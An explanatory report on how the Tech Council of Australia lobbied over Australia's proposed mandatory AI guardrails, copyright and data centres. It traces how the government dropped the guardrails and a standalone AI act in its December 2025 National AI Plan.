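# The Tech Council of Australia and the December 2025 National AI Plan

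## The 2024 guardrails proposal and the Tech Council's position, 2023 to 2024

The Tech Council of Australia is the main lobby group for Australia's technology industry. Since 2023 it has taken part in a national debate over whether the country needs a law specifically for artificial intelligence (AI). The government moved towards such a law in September 2024, when it proposed ten legal duties, called mandatory guardrails, for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. Its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 set the guardrails aside and relied on existing laws. In November 2026 the government again proposed mandatory rules, this time for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day.

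The Tech Council describes itself as the sector's peak industry body, meaning that it represents the whole industry to government. It had more than 160 member companies in October 2023, according to its submission to a state parliamentary inquiry, *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023). They ranged from business software and telecommunications firms to venture capital funds. Swan (2024), in the Sydney Morning Herald report *Time-Consuming and Costly*, named Atlassian, Canva, Culture Amp and Telstra as members, and InnovationAus, in *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*, added Google and Microsoft. The membership includes both companies that build large AI models and companies that mostly use other people's, so a rule aimed at developers would affect some members more than others.

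Kate Pounder was chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia when the federal government opened its consultation on AI rules in June 2023, and Damian Kassabgi had taken over by September 2024. The organisation had some standing in Canberra. In 2023 it was a partner in the Responsible AI Network of the National AI Centre, then part of the national science agency, CSIRO. It also forecast with Microsoft that generative AI could add A$45 billion to A$115 billion a year to the economy by 2030. The government quoted that forecast in its news release announcing the guardrails, which Scimex reprinted in *Expert Reaction*.

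### The 2024 proposals paper

The 2023 consultation ran from 1 June to 4 August, and ministers responded in January 2024 with the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. They concluded that voluntary commitments by companies would not be enough to prevent harm, and they appointed a temporary expert group to advise on binding rules. This led to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the 2024 proposals paper, published on 5 September. The paper argued that existing laws left gaps because many of them bind the businesses that use AI rather than those that develop it, and mostly deal with harm after it has happened.

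An AI system could count as high-risk because of its use. Under the proposed principles, an organisation would have to consider how severe, widespread and likely any harm would be to a person's human rights, physical or mental health, safety or legal position, to groups of people, and to the economy, society, environment and rule of law. The European Union and Canada had instead listed high-risk uses, and the department asked respondents which method they preferred. Principles can cover new technology, but firms must judge for themselves whether their systems are high-risk. A list is easier to follow but can include harmless uses.

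The department treated general-purpose AI models, which people can adapt to many tasks, separately. Because nobody can foresee every use of such a model, it proposed to apply the guardrails to all of them. This was probably the widest part of the proposal. The department also asked whether a technical threshold would work better, such as 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations used in training. The University of Sydney objected that the proposal would catch low-risk uses, including some of the university's own chatbots. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, the policy group Good Ancestors supported real obligations on frontier developers but thought that a single set of guardrails for every model and company would regulate some too much and others too little.

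Four of the ten guardrails would require organisations to manage an AI system's risks, govern its data, test and monitor it, and keep it under human oversight. Another three would require them to tell users about AI-made decisions and content, give affected people a way to challenge outcomes, and share information along the supply chain. The remaining three would require them to demonstrate compliance through a published accountability process, records that outsiders can inspect, and a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the other guardrails.

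For example, the department classed a service that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job as high-risk, because it can shut a person out of work and discriminate against whole groups. Software that pre-fills payroll forms from attendance data would probably not be high-risk. The developer of the CV scanner would have to check that its training data were lawful and representative, test the scanner on different groups of applicants, and explain its limits to the employer. The employer would have to tell applicants about the AI, give a qualified person the means to review and reverse its decisions, handle complaints from rejected candidates, and report serious failures to the developer. Someone would also have to certify the scanner before it went on the market, and again after any significant change. The department left open whether the developer, an outside assessor or a regulator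 would do this, a choice that would significantly affect the cost.

The department offered three legal routes, and all of them were meant to make the guardrails binding:

- **Amending existing laws one by one.** Businesses would deal with regulators they already know, and firms in a single sector would face less duplication. The department expected slow and patchy results, because agencies might define terms differently or give AI a low priority. Duties that apply before a product's release would be possible only where the existing law already allows them, as it does for medical devices.
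- **Framework legislation.** One statute would hold a common set of definitions and guardrails, but these would have no force until other laws referred to them. Existing regulators would enforce them with existing penalties. Definitions would become consistent, while gaps in the regulators' powers would remain.
- **A standalone AI act.** Its duties would be enforceable in their own right and would reach developers directly. An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce them. Officials listed duplicated obligations, harder coordination between regulators, and the time and money needed to set up enforcement as the drawbacks.

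Officials said the standalone act would provide the greatest consistency, but the government had not chosen an option when Swan reported on the submissions in mid-October.

### What the Tech Council asked for

The Tech Council's position on which laws should regulate AI hardly changed in two years. When the government released its 2023 discussion paper, Pounder called it a "common misconception" that AI in Australia was unregulated, since privacy, anti-discrimination, consumer and workplace safety laws already applied. She backed the plan to look for gaps in those laws first, and said it was time to discuss whether stronger governance was needed. The Tech Council's submission to that consultation accepted that new "guardrails and regulations" were necessary, InnovationAus reported, but opposed a standalone act and a single AI regulator.

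The Tech Council explained its reasoning at greatest length in its New South Wales submission of October 2023, which repeats parts of its federal submission word for word. It compared AI to manufacturing, a broad set of techniques for making very different products whose risks depend on where people use them. Australia has no manufacturing act, but specialist regulators oversee medical products and food, and a competition and consumer regulator oversees product safety. The Tech Council wanted AI handled the same way, through technology-neutral laws (which apply whatever technology a business uses), sector rules and international standards.

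The comparison works well for a diagnostic tool or a credit-scoring system, but less well for a general-purpose model used in products across a dozen sectors, because each regulator sees only the products in its own sector. The Tech Council partly conceded this when it listed the unsettled question of who is responsible for what along the AI supply chain as a gap. It also listed unclear guidance from regulators, poor coordination between them, and outdated privacy and copyright law.

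Instead of a new regulator, it proposed a temporary or permanent body of technical, legal, academic and industry experts to help existing regulators build their knowledge of AI and interpret their own laws. The body would only advise, and existing regulators would remain responsible for enforcement.

The Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary*, a briefing for members on the 2024 proposals paper, is more favourable than the group's record on an AI act might suggest. It welcomes the government's progress and supports "the release of the voluntary standard and the proposals paper for mandatory safeguards". The voluntary standard was a non-binding companion to the guardrails. The Tech Council told members that it favoured options that used the expertise of well-established regulators. It also raised questions about the thresholds for high-risk AI, enforcement, and whether companies would assess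 themselves. SmartCompany reported that Kassabgi publicly supported the proposals paper in much the same words.

The Tech Council made its formal submission in October 2024. In the passages Swan quoted, it again rejected an overarching AI act and a single regulator. It called a new regulator "time-consuming and costly" and predicted that it would leave expertise "siloed" in one part of government.

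A company could oppose a new AI act without opposing every mandatory duty. It might, for example, accept a legal duty to test its hiring software if that duty were part of employment or discrimination law. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, went further than the Tech Council and questioned the case for the guardrails themselves. It doubted that more rules would raise public trust in AI, which was one of the government's main reasons for proposing them.

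The Tech Council's documents support the narrower reading that it opposed the act and the single regulator but said it accepted some binding safeguards for high-risk uses. That acceptance was loose, because supporting the release of a paper on mandatory safeguards falls short of endorsing the ten guardrails, and the council raised questions about thresholds and enforcement, which would determine how much the guardrails required in practice. Opposing the act could also weaken the safeguards, since without a new act companies would have these duties only if Parliament or regulators wrote them into existing laws.

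### How the submissions divided

The consultation closed on 4 October 2024 and drew over 300 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*. Ed Husic, then the industry and science minister, saw overwhelming support for action on high-risk AI but disagreement about its form. Swan reported that human rights organisations, media companies and many academic institutions wanted a standalone act, while Atlassian and the four big banks did not. Fewer submitters shared the Tech Council's position on an act than opposed it, though this is a poor guide to public opinion because submitters chose to take part.

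Others held views similar to the Tech Council's. The Business Council of Australia's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023) had already argued that existing laws largely covered AI. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) supported clear, risk-based rules with room for flexibility, and the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, submitted *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024). On the other side, CHOICE, a large consumer group, supported standalone legislation in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). A Senate select committee, in a separate inquiry, also called for dedicated, whole-of-economy legislation on high-risk AI, as iTnews reported in *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*.

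The department agreed with the Tech Council that a regulator would take time and resources to establish. Supporters of an act thought it was worth the money. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN), which represents phone and internet users, argued in its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) that rules can't be enforced without a well-resourced regulator. Science & Technology Australia's *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) argued that a single AI agency would reduce the burden on small businesses by giving them one point of contact. Amending laws one at a time also has costs, since a company that works across several sectors may face several versions of the same duty. Neither the department's comparison of the options nor the passages Swan quoted gave figures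 for these costs, so it is hard to say which option would have been cheaper.

In 2023 the Tech Council warned that AI-specific rules on top of technology-neutral ones would add complexity and confusion. Bodies outside industry were also concerned about duplication. The OAIC, the federal privacy regulator, supported the guardrails but preferred framework legislation, partly because a separate AI regulator could duplicate the work of other regulators. The Human Technology Institute's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2024) also called for any guardrails law to build on existing laws and their enforcement.

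The department's answer was to let a sector's own law take precedence wherever it already met the AI act's standard. ACCAN similarly described the act as a default baseline, with room for sector rules. That would deal with much of the problem in principle, but regulators would have to agree, sector by sector, on which existing duties were good enough. The Tech Council doubted that a new regulator would improve this sort of coordination.

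The two sides were closer on siloed expertise than their conclusions suggest. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) backed a standalone act and an independent AI Commissioner, but proposed that the commissioner build up existing regulators' ability to deal with AI. The Tech Council wanted its expert body to do much the same. The two disagreed mainly about powers, because the commission wanted an independent statutory office with a role in enforcement as well as advice. The department criticised the Tech Council's preferred route as siloed, and expected separate amendments to produce different requirements in different sectors.

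The commission also conceded that an act was neither "a panacea nor a timely solution" to the most pressing harms. It wanted targeted reforms, such as the new criminal offences for sexual deepfakes, to go ahead without waiting for an act. The Consumer Policy Research Centre (CPRC 2024) likewise called the guardrails and an AI act steps in the right direction, and asked for reform of consumer and privacy law as well. These groups wanted targeted reform in addition to an act, while the Tech Council had asked for it instead of one.

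The Tech Council warned that new AI rules would risk driving investment offshore if the government combined them with tighter regulation in areas such as copyright. Officials expected that matching other countries' rules would attract foreign investment and make exporting easier. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) treated regulation and growth as compatible, recommending an AI act alongside a national investment strategy for skills and high-performance computing. As evidence of weak investment, the Tech Council noted that Australia attracted just 0.3 per cent of the world's venture capital, based on data for 2017 to 2021. Australia had no AI act in those years, so the figure does not show how one would affect investment.

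## How the guardrails lost support within government, January to November 2025

The first public sign that the guardrails might not go ahead came while Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed them, was still in office. In January 2025 he said the government was in "the final stages" of its work. By 31 March, about a month before the federal election, Riley had reported in *Husic’s AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump* that the government had paused the plan because the new US administration was taking the opposite approach. That day, ChannelLife Australia's *Australia pauses AI regulation plans amid safety concerns* (2025) covered a digital rights group's protest against the pause.

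Ministers made no formal announcement at the time. In August, ten months after consultation closed, Rountree, Lu and colleagues (2025) at the law firm Allens noted in *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* that the government had yet to indicate a direction.

### The change of minister

Labor won the election in May, and Husic then lost his ministry in a factional deal, according to ABC News (2026). Tim Ayres, until then an assistant minister for manufacturing and trade, replaced him and joined the cabinet. The Guardian described the guardrails and the discussion of a standalone act as one of his more immediate challenges. In an early interview, Ayres accepted that "there may be a requirement to change our laws", but stressed the need to build up existing regulators.

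Henry Fraser, a legal academic at Queensland University of Technology, says the process "evaporated" when Ayres took over, but the March report suggests that the proposal was already in trouble. The history of the AI Advisory Body, a permanent expert panel that Husic had promised in 2024 at a cost of A$21.6 million, is a second, weaker sign of trouble. *AI Body Scrapped After 15 Months of Preparation and $188K Spent* (Evans, 2026), which draws on internal emails, reports that the department had narrowed about 270 candidates to 12, and that in February 2025 Husic asked the 12 for the paperwork needed to appoint them. They then heard little for six months. An election would have held up appointments in any case, so the silence doesn't prove that anyone had changed their mind before May.

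The emails are clearer about August. On 7 August, an adviser to Ayres asked the department when it would tell the candidates about "the minister's decision" not to proceed. The same day, The Guardian's *Labor under pressure on plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported opposition complaints that ministers were giving mixed messages about new AI laws. Four days later, *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation* (Sakkal, 2025) cited four government sources, two of them ministers, who said Labor was moving away from new laws. Ayres was instead working on a lighter model that would rely mostly on existing laws.

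Labor's parliamentary caucus was split. Husic, now a backbencher, still wanted an act and warned that a "Whac-A-Mole regulatory approach" would need correcting later. Michelle Ananda-Rajah, a Labor senator who had researched medical AI before entering parliament, was "trenchantly opposed" to his model, which she thought would stifle a local industry. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) wanted a law barring businesses from using AI unless they had reached agreements with their workers. Treasurer Jim Chalmers said he was looking for a "sensible middle path".

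Chalmers was due to host an economic roundtable later that month, and Sakkal expected business groups and unions to clash over AI there. The decision on the advisory body and the leaks to Sakkal came before the roundtable, so it may have confirmed the government's direction but probably did not set it. Ayres's office nonetheless mentioned it in talking points prepared in case anyone asked why the advisory body was not going ahead. The office wrote that the government was getting expertise through the roundtables and considering submissions to the Productivity Commission's inquiries.

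After that, ministers' statements consistently leaned away from new AI regulation. In mid-August Ayres promised an "Australian approach" to regulation, as Information Age's *Australia Expected to Abandon Dedicated AI Laws* (2025) reported, and in September he spoke of "ruling out thickets of regulation that would discourage investment". By late October he had told employers, in *Speech to the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry’s Business Leaders’ Summit*, that consumer, privacy, online safety and competition laws "apply to AI right now". He also rejected "new national bureaucracies" to oversee AI in workplaces. Five weeks before the plan's release, there was little doubt about what it would contain on regulation.

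### The Productivity Commission's argument

The Productivity Commission made the most detailed case to the government for changing course. In January 2024 it published a stepped test for new AI rules, and in October 2024 it applied the test to the guardrails. Under the test, the government should add nothing if existing laws and regulators already deal with a risk. If they don't, it should first try to clarify or amend those laws and give regulators the money and training to enforce them. It should introduce new regulation only as a last resort, and only if the benefits exceed the costs.

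The Commission wanted the government to compare AI with what would happen without it, rather than with a risk-free world. For example, it would compare a self-driving car with a competent human driver, and a diagnostic tool in a remote town with the shortage of doctors there. For general-purpose models, the Commission advised waiting to see which harms emerged.

On this test, the Commission ruled out a standalone act because it expected one to overlap with existing laws and leave the courts to settle its scope. It saw advantages in amending laws one by one, but would consider framework legislation if that proved more consistent and easier to amend. It added that if regulators lacked the resources to deal with AI, governments could provide them.

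The Commission expressed doubts close to the Tech Council's position nine months before the Tech Council's mid-2025 campaign, so that campaign can't have caused them. The Tech Council could have influenced the Commission earlier, because it had been making similar arguments since 2023.

Chalmers commissioned a wider inquiry into data and digital technology from the Productivity Commission in December 2024. The Commission published its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), on 5 August 2025. The report started from the premise that AI mostly makes existing harms easier to cause or more common, and seldom creates new ones. It therefore recommended gap analyses first. The regulator or department that knew a field would look at how people use AI there, how much harm AI adds, and whether current rules cover it. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates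 medicines and medical devices, had just finished such a review, and Treasury was still working on one for consumer law.

The Commission said AI-specific law should be a "last resort", for cases where the government could neither adapt existing rules nor write technology-neutral ones. It wanted the government to pause any steps to make the guardrails mandatory until the reviews were complete. This was more than it had asked for in 2024, when it objected mainly to one of the three legal routes. The Commission still did not ask the government to abandon the guardrails, which could return for any harm that nothing else would cover.

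The Commission thought the guardrails were sensible practice for many businesses but objected to imposing them on every high-risk use. The TGA had found close parallels to all ten guardrails in its own rules, so a company selling an AI medical device might have to show twice that it met similar requirements. A badly drafted act could cause this duplication, but the department's proposal to give equivalent sector laws precedence would avoid much of it.

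The Commission also argued that the prospect of heavy regulation alone deters investors. Its evidence was mixed. The Australian Information Industry Association described a "wait-and-see" effect, but the software company MYOB mainly wanted to know what was happening to the guardrails and when. Montu, a healthcare company, feared overreach but added that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". At least some of this uncertainty came from the delay, and a pause could prolong it. The Commission proposed that the government state a strong preference for technology-neutral rules, so that companies could treat a costly economy-wide law as unlikely. It conceded that it was hard to know how much these worries had reduced investment.

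The report's best-known number was A$116 billion, the extra GDP that AI might add over a decade. The Commission began with studies that put AI's effect on multifactor productivity (output from a given mix of labour and capital) at 0.5 to 13 per cent over ten years. It judged gains above 2.3 per cent likely. It converted 2.3 per cent into a labour productivity gain of about 4.3 per cent, then applied that to today's population, employment and working hours. The result equals 4.3 per cent of an economy of about A$2.7 trillion. The Commission called the calculation "back of the envelope" and stressed how uncertain it was.

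This calculation estimates how much AI might add to the economy, but not how much the guardrails would reduce that amount. Evans later summarised the Commission's advice as a warning that the guardrails risked "throttling" the A$116 billion, which is a stronger link than the calculation supports.

### Objections to the pause

The most probing criticism came from the Gradient Institute, a research non-profit, in *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025). The institute replaced "AI" in the Commission's recommendations with another new technology, such as a form of transport, and found that the principles would be the same. It thought they suited older kinds of AI, such as credit scoring, but not the most advanced general-purpose systems. These systems' abilities change unpredictably, people keep finding new uses for them, and even their developers understand little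 about how they work. A gap analysis based on known uses could be out of date soon after it was finished. A pause also assumes that waiting is safe, which the Commission had not shown.

However, the institute wanted a national body to research and monitor advanced AI so that later rules would have a scientific basis. It did not conclude that the government should legislate immediately, so ministers could accept much of what it proposed and still drop the guardrails. The AI Safety Institute they announced in November has a broadly similar job to the body it wanted.

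Other critics wanted rules soon. The ACTU accused the Commission of accepting the technology companies' arguments "hook, line and sinker", according to techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*. Digital Rights Watch's *Productivity Commission promotes big tech's regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025) made much the same charge. The Commission's 2024 submission weakens the accusation somewhat, because it applied a general cost-benefit test that an economic adviser might well favour without any lobbying.

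Davis, Sacher and Santow also criticised the projections in *HTI submission to Productivity Commission interim report*, calling for them to include the costs of AI's risks and a realistic view of who would receive the gains. Hipolito (2025) reported in *ACS urges prompt, risk-based AI rules to boost skills & trust* that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology professionals, supported much of the interim report but warned that a pause could itself damage business certainty, as well as public trust.

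### The Tech Council's copyright campaign

While the guardrails stalled, the Tech Council focused its public advocacy on copyright. Scott Farquhar, a co-founder of the software company Atlassian, had become the council's chair in March 2025. In a July speech at the National Press Club, he called for a text and data mining exemption, which would let AI developers train models on protected works without permission. Training involves copying those works, and Australian copyright law covers only copying done in Australia, so developers can avoid it by training elsewhere. Farquhar called this a "perverse situation" in which creators received no money and Australia missed the economic benefits of training and hosting models.

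In August the Commission asked for views on such an exemption, which would cover only uses that were fair in the circumstances. It had previously recommended a broader "fair use" rule like that of the United States. Rountree and colleagues doubted that the fairness limit would mean much when training copies whole works on a vast scale. They also pointed out that the proposal went further than the British exception, which is limited to non-commercial use, and the European one, which lets copyright owners opt out.

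Executives at the media companies News Corp and Nine called the idea theft. Ananda-Rajah defended it as a way to help Australian developers such as Maincode, which was building a local alternative to ChatGPT. But Maincode's chief executive, Dave Lemphers, called the change wrong.

The campaign also caused trouble inside the Tech Council. Capital Brief's *Big Tech vs Little Tech rift threatens to erupt* described a renewed argument over whether the council represented Australian start-ups or had become a mouthpiece for global companies. The council had begun with early-stage firms and later courted larger members whose fees could pay for serious lobbying. The dispute matters for judging the council's influence because a position that suits Microsoft or OpenAI may not suit a small Australian company that creates content or buys AI services.

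The Tech Council then softened its position. A spokesperson said the council was talking to members and other groups about an approach that would allow AI training and pay creators, according to Capital Brief's *Tech Council holds member talks on copyright to find path forward*.

In October Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out any text and data mining exemption and told the technology and creative industries to find workable solutions together, iTnews' *Government rules out AI training exemption in copyright laws* reported. She sent the matter to an existing reference group, which would look at licensing and a possible small claims forum. The Tech Council said it would take part. It had campaigned harder for the exemption than for anything else that year, and it lost only weeks before the government set aside the guardrails.

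The Tech Council is not known to have publicly asked the government in 2025 to pause or drop the guardrails. Its reported statements that year were mostly about copyright and data centres. It could have made the request privately or in a less prominent submission, and its opposition to a standalone act was already on record. The Commission's interim report cites the Tech Council's response to its inquiry on the use of AI for administrative tasks, but quotes other organisations in the passage on regulatory uncertainty.

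### Lobbying and access

The Tech Council had access to ministers, most clearly at its own National Tech Summit at Sydney Town Hall, which *Australia's AI policy vacuum* (Barrett, 2025) dates to 16 September. Ayres made his remark about thickets of regulation there. In *Address at the National Tech Summit*, he thanked Farquhar and chief executive Damian Kassabgi by name, told the audience to take its responsibilities seriously, and said that AI companies should deal "fairly and lawfully" with copyright holders. But by September Ayres had already scrapped the advisory body and ministers had told Sakkal where policy was going, so the speech is better evidence of a friendly relationship than of the Tech Council changing anyone's mind.

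Individual companies also had direct contact with policymakers. *Australia*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, lists several examples. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, met Australian policymakers in August 2024, shortly before the guardrails paper came out, and warned publicly against over-regulation. In July 2025 OpenAI presented an economic blueprint for Australia to an audience that included senior officials and elected representatives. The following month Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, was due to lead a delegation to the United States to meet executives from OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services.

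These companies also belong to several lobby groups, so the same argument can reach a minister through each of them. According to SOMO, Microsoft paid for the economic forecast it produced with the Tech Council, then cited it in its own submission. The main argument over the guardrails was about general-purpose models. DIGI, a lobby group for digital platforms, urged the government not to class them all as high-risk, and Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google took a similar approach. DIGI told SOMO that it was trying to keep low-risk tools such as customer service chatbots out of the rules, not to shield dangerous uses.

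SOMO considers Australia's lobbying transparency weak. Its account relies on submissions, public events and interviews with three experts. These sources can show what companies wanted, but not what they said to ministers in private. The emails about the advisory body come from inside government, and the passages Evans quotes mention the roundtables and the Commission but not the Tech Council.

Those emails also suggest that industry did not get everything it wanted. Ayres scrapped a panel that could have done some of the work of the expert body the Tech Council had proposed in 2023. Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, complained in *Labor silences business and panders to unions on AI* that business had lost a link to government.

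### Other pressures on the government

Labor had made productivity a priority for its second term, and Sakkal's sources linked the lighter approach to AI directly to Chalmers's agenda. Husic, who had clashed with Chalmers in cabinet, was the guardrails' strongest supporter, and he was removed as the treasurer's priorities were gaining influence. Like the Tech Council, the opposition Coalition and other business groups, including the Business Council of Australia, were pressing for less regulation.

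An Australian act would also have looked more unusual internationally in August 2025 than when the department proposed it. In 2024 officials could point to the European Union and Canada as models. By mid-2025 Canada's bill had stalled, Japan had passed a law without penalties, and Britain had postponed its own plans. The Commission argued that Australia, which imports most of its AI, should generally follow international rules rather than invent its own.

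Husic blames pressure from Washington. "We blinked in the face of Donald Trump," he told ABC News in 2026. He said that Australia's social media laws were already drawing attacks from Trump and Elon Musk, and that the government decided to avoid another fight. Ayres denies that the Trump administration played any part, and points to the ban on social media for under-16s as proof that Labor will regulate large technology companies.

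Both men have an interest in having their version believed. Husic was no longer a minister when the government made its final decision, but he was in charge when the March report attributed the pause to Trump, so his explanation deserves more weight for that earlier period. A government may be willing to have one such dispute and still avoid a second, so the social media ban doesn't settle the matter. In October Australia and the United States agreed to develop a technology deal covering AI investment. That was too late to explain the change of direction in August, but it gave ministers another reason to keep to the new direction.

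Competition for data centres also worked against the guardrails. In his October speech Ayres promoted Australia's land, clean energy potential and access to advanced chips, and praised a A$4.5 billion project in Tasmania. Yet investors and the Tech Council named copyright law most clearly as an obstacle, and the government refused to give way on it. In *Interview with Kieran Gilbert, Sky News*, on the day of the plan's release, the interviewer asked whether ministers had taken a soft approach to avoid scaring investors. Ayres said that this was not the main reason.

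## What the plan gave the Tech Council, and how observers read it

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *National AI Plan* (2025) on 2 December, with a foreword by Ayres and Charlton. The plan has three goals: capturing the economic opportunities of AI, spreading the benefits, and keeping Australians safe. It covers regulation under the safety goal, after the chapters on data centres, investment, skills and public services.

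### What happened to the guardrails

The plan mentions neither the ten guardrails the government had earlier proposed nor a standalone act. The government wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and that regulators would stay responsible for harms in their own fields. It did not explain why the gaps its department had found in 2024 no longer called for the guardrails.

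The two ministers repeated the line about existing laws in a joint statement, on which MLex based *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025). In *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, ABC 7.30*, broadcast that day, Ferguson put it to Ayres that the government had once been looking at an AI act and much tougher guardrails. He did not dispute that it had given them up.

One of the three legal routes in the 2024 proposals paper was to amend existing laws one by one. The plan also relies on existing laws and regulators, but it leaves out the guardrails that the amendments would have added. Under the 2024 proposal, an employer that used AI to screen CVs would have had to tell applicants and give them a way to challenge the result. The plan leaves that employer subject to the same discrimination, privacy and workplace laws as before. The closest equivalent to the guardrails is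 the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption*, a set of six voluntary practices from October 2025.

The government said it was also modernising the Privacy Act, considering restrictions on "nudify" apps, and examining whether workplace relations law could deal with AI. Treasury had finished its review of consumer law and found that Australians had the same protections for AI products as for any others, with only minor points to clarify. These reviews resemble the gap analyses that the Productivity Commission wanted. But the Commission had proposed only pausing the guardrails, and the plan contains no date or test for returning to them, so they are better described as abandoned than paused.

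Ministers did leave themselves room to change course. Regulators would report gaps in the law to the new AI Safety Institute, and the government said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was necessary. It acted sooner than the plan suggested. By July 2026 it had set up an Office of AI to develop mandatory standards, according to the legal guide Legal 500.

### The AI Safety Institute and the abandoned advisory body

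The ministers had announced the institute on 25 November, a week before the plan. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton) said it would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and advise where laws might need updating. Officials called the institute "a key element" of Australia's regulatory approach in an internal brief that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) later released.

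The plan divides the institute's work between "upstream" risks and "downstream" harms. Upstream risks, such as a model's ability to help write malicious software, come from the model's capabilities and how its developer built and trained it. Downstream harms, such as a biased hiring decision, are those people suffer when someone uses the system. The institute would study upstream risks through its own technical work and with similar institutes abroad. For downstream harms, it would mostly inform and advise the regulators already responsible.

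The institute's role in enforcement was unclear at first. In November the ministers promised that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The plan gave it the job of supporting existing regulators in doing this. Ferguson had to ask Ayres twice whether the institute would have its own powers before Ayres answered that "right now it's going to advise", while departments and regulators would act. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026) to the Senate inquiry on AI confirmed that the institute "will not be a regulator".

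AAP's *AI on a budget* reported that the institute received A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million in its first financial year. AAP put the budget of the institute's British counterpart at $120 million a year, about 16 times the Australian average. Britain's larger economy accounts for only part of that difference. Regulators are supposed to report legal gaps to the institute, so with a small staff, ministers could take longer to learn that an existing law isn't working.

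Nine days after the plan's release, Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reported that the department had confirmed, in written answers to the Senate, that it would not create the AI Advisory Body. The 2024 budget had set aside A$21.6 million for both the body and changes to the National AI Centre. The department spent A$188,337 selecting members, including advertising, recruitment and background checks, according to Information Age's *Govt spent $200k on AI group before axing it*. A government spokesperson said a "more dynamic and responsive approach" had superseded the body.

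The institute can do some of what the panel would have done, such as giving ministers technical advice. It is less able to replace the panel's independent advice, because it sits inside the industry department, whereas the panel's members would have come from civil society, industry and universities. The institute is supposed to consult unions, businesses and researchers, but it will decide how much weight to give their views.

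### New commitments and existing programs

Most of the money in the plan was not new. The government counted more than A$460 million for AI and related work, which it described as "existing funding already available or committed". About A$362 million of this was for research grants. The rest covered postgraduate scholarships, the National AI Centre and help for small businesses. The plan also refers to A$1 billion from the National Reconstruction Fund, a government investment fund, for critical technologies including AI. The government's April 2026 response lists that sum among its existing investments.

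The clearest new funding measure was an "AI Accelerator", a special round of the Cooperative Research Centres program, which supports partnerships between businesses and researchers. The plan does not give an amount for it. By April 2026 the government had scheduled one round for individual projects in 2026 and another for full research centres in 2027. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE 2025) raised few objections to the programs themselves, but said that the plan set out existing initiatives without committing enough investment to skills or new AI industries.

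The government promised national principles for data centres, which it was still writing with the states and territories. These would cover matters such as bringing new renewable energy online and using efficient cooling. Ministers were also "exploring" whether governments could coordinate approvals for projects that followed the principles. Since 2023, companies had announced data centre plans that could grow to more than A$100 billion. Data centres used about 2 per cent of the power from the main eastern grid in 2024, and the market operator expected their demand to triple by 2030.

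Ayres told Ferguson that making large operators pay for their own power generation was "exactly the kind of principle" he wanted to pursue with the states. But in April 2026 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the principles as voluntary, so they would work mainly by offering companies easier approval.

The skills chapter is also largely a list of programs already under way, such as short courses at public training colleges that had attracted more than 150,000 enrolments. The government added a promise to work with unions and employers on how workplaces introduce AI. It also planned an online platform for business guidance and was considering opening more public datasets for AI training. These measures would help some technology companies, but they are small next to the private investment the government hoped to attract.

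### Requests and outcomes

The table below compares the Tech Council's main public requests since 2023 with the government's decisions up to the end of 2025. "Further than asked" means the government removed more regulation than the Tech Council had publicly requested.

| What the Tech Council wanted | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No standalone AI act | Relied on existing laws | Met |
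| No single AI regulator | Created an institute that only advises | Met |
| Use of existing regulators | Left enforcement with them | Met |
| Mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses, which it supported in general terms in September 2024 | Dropped the guardrails | Further than asked |
| An expert body to advise regulators | Scrapped the planned panel but gave the institute similar work | Partly met |
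| A text and data mining exemption | Ruled it out | Refused |
| Support for data centres and AI investment | Promised data centre principles and a new funding round | Partly met |

The entry on mandatory safeguards depends on how seriously one takes the Tech Council of Australia's loosely worded support for them in 2024. Some of its members may have been pleased that the government dropped the safeguards. But part of the industry got less regulation than it had asked for. The Australian Information Industry Association, another technology lobby group, had a seat on the expert group that advised on the safeguards, and AIIA (2024) urged the government to adopt them "swiftly", before the next election.

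Not every Tech Council member lost out from the refusal on copyright. Farquhar and others had argued that an exemption could bring billions of dollars into local data centres. But someone at a meeting submitted a question complaining that the campaign "primarily benefits a small segment" of members, according to a screenshot cited in Capital Brief's *Copyright dynamite*. The questioner wanted the council's submission to deal more broadly with how the government regulates technology.

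The three "met" entries in the table are weaker evidence of effective lobbying than they first appear, because they mostly come from a single decision. The standalone act would have brought an independent AI regulator, so the government granted all three requests by declining to legislate. The requests were also to leave the law roughly as it was. A government can satisfy such requests by doing nothing, whether because a lobbyist persuaded it or because it changed ministers, ran short of time or had other priorities.

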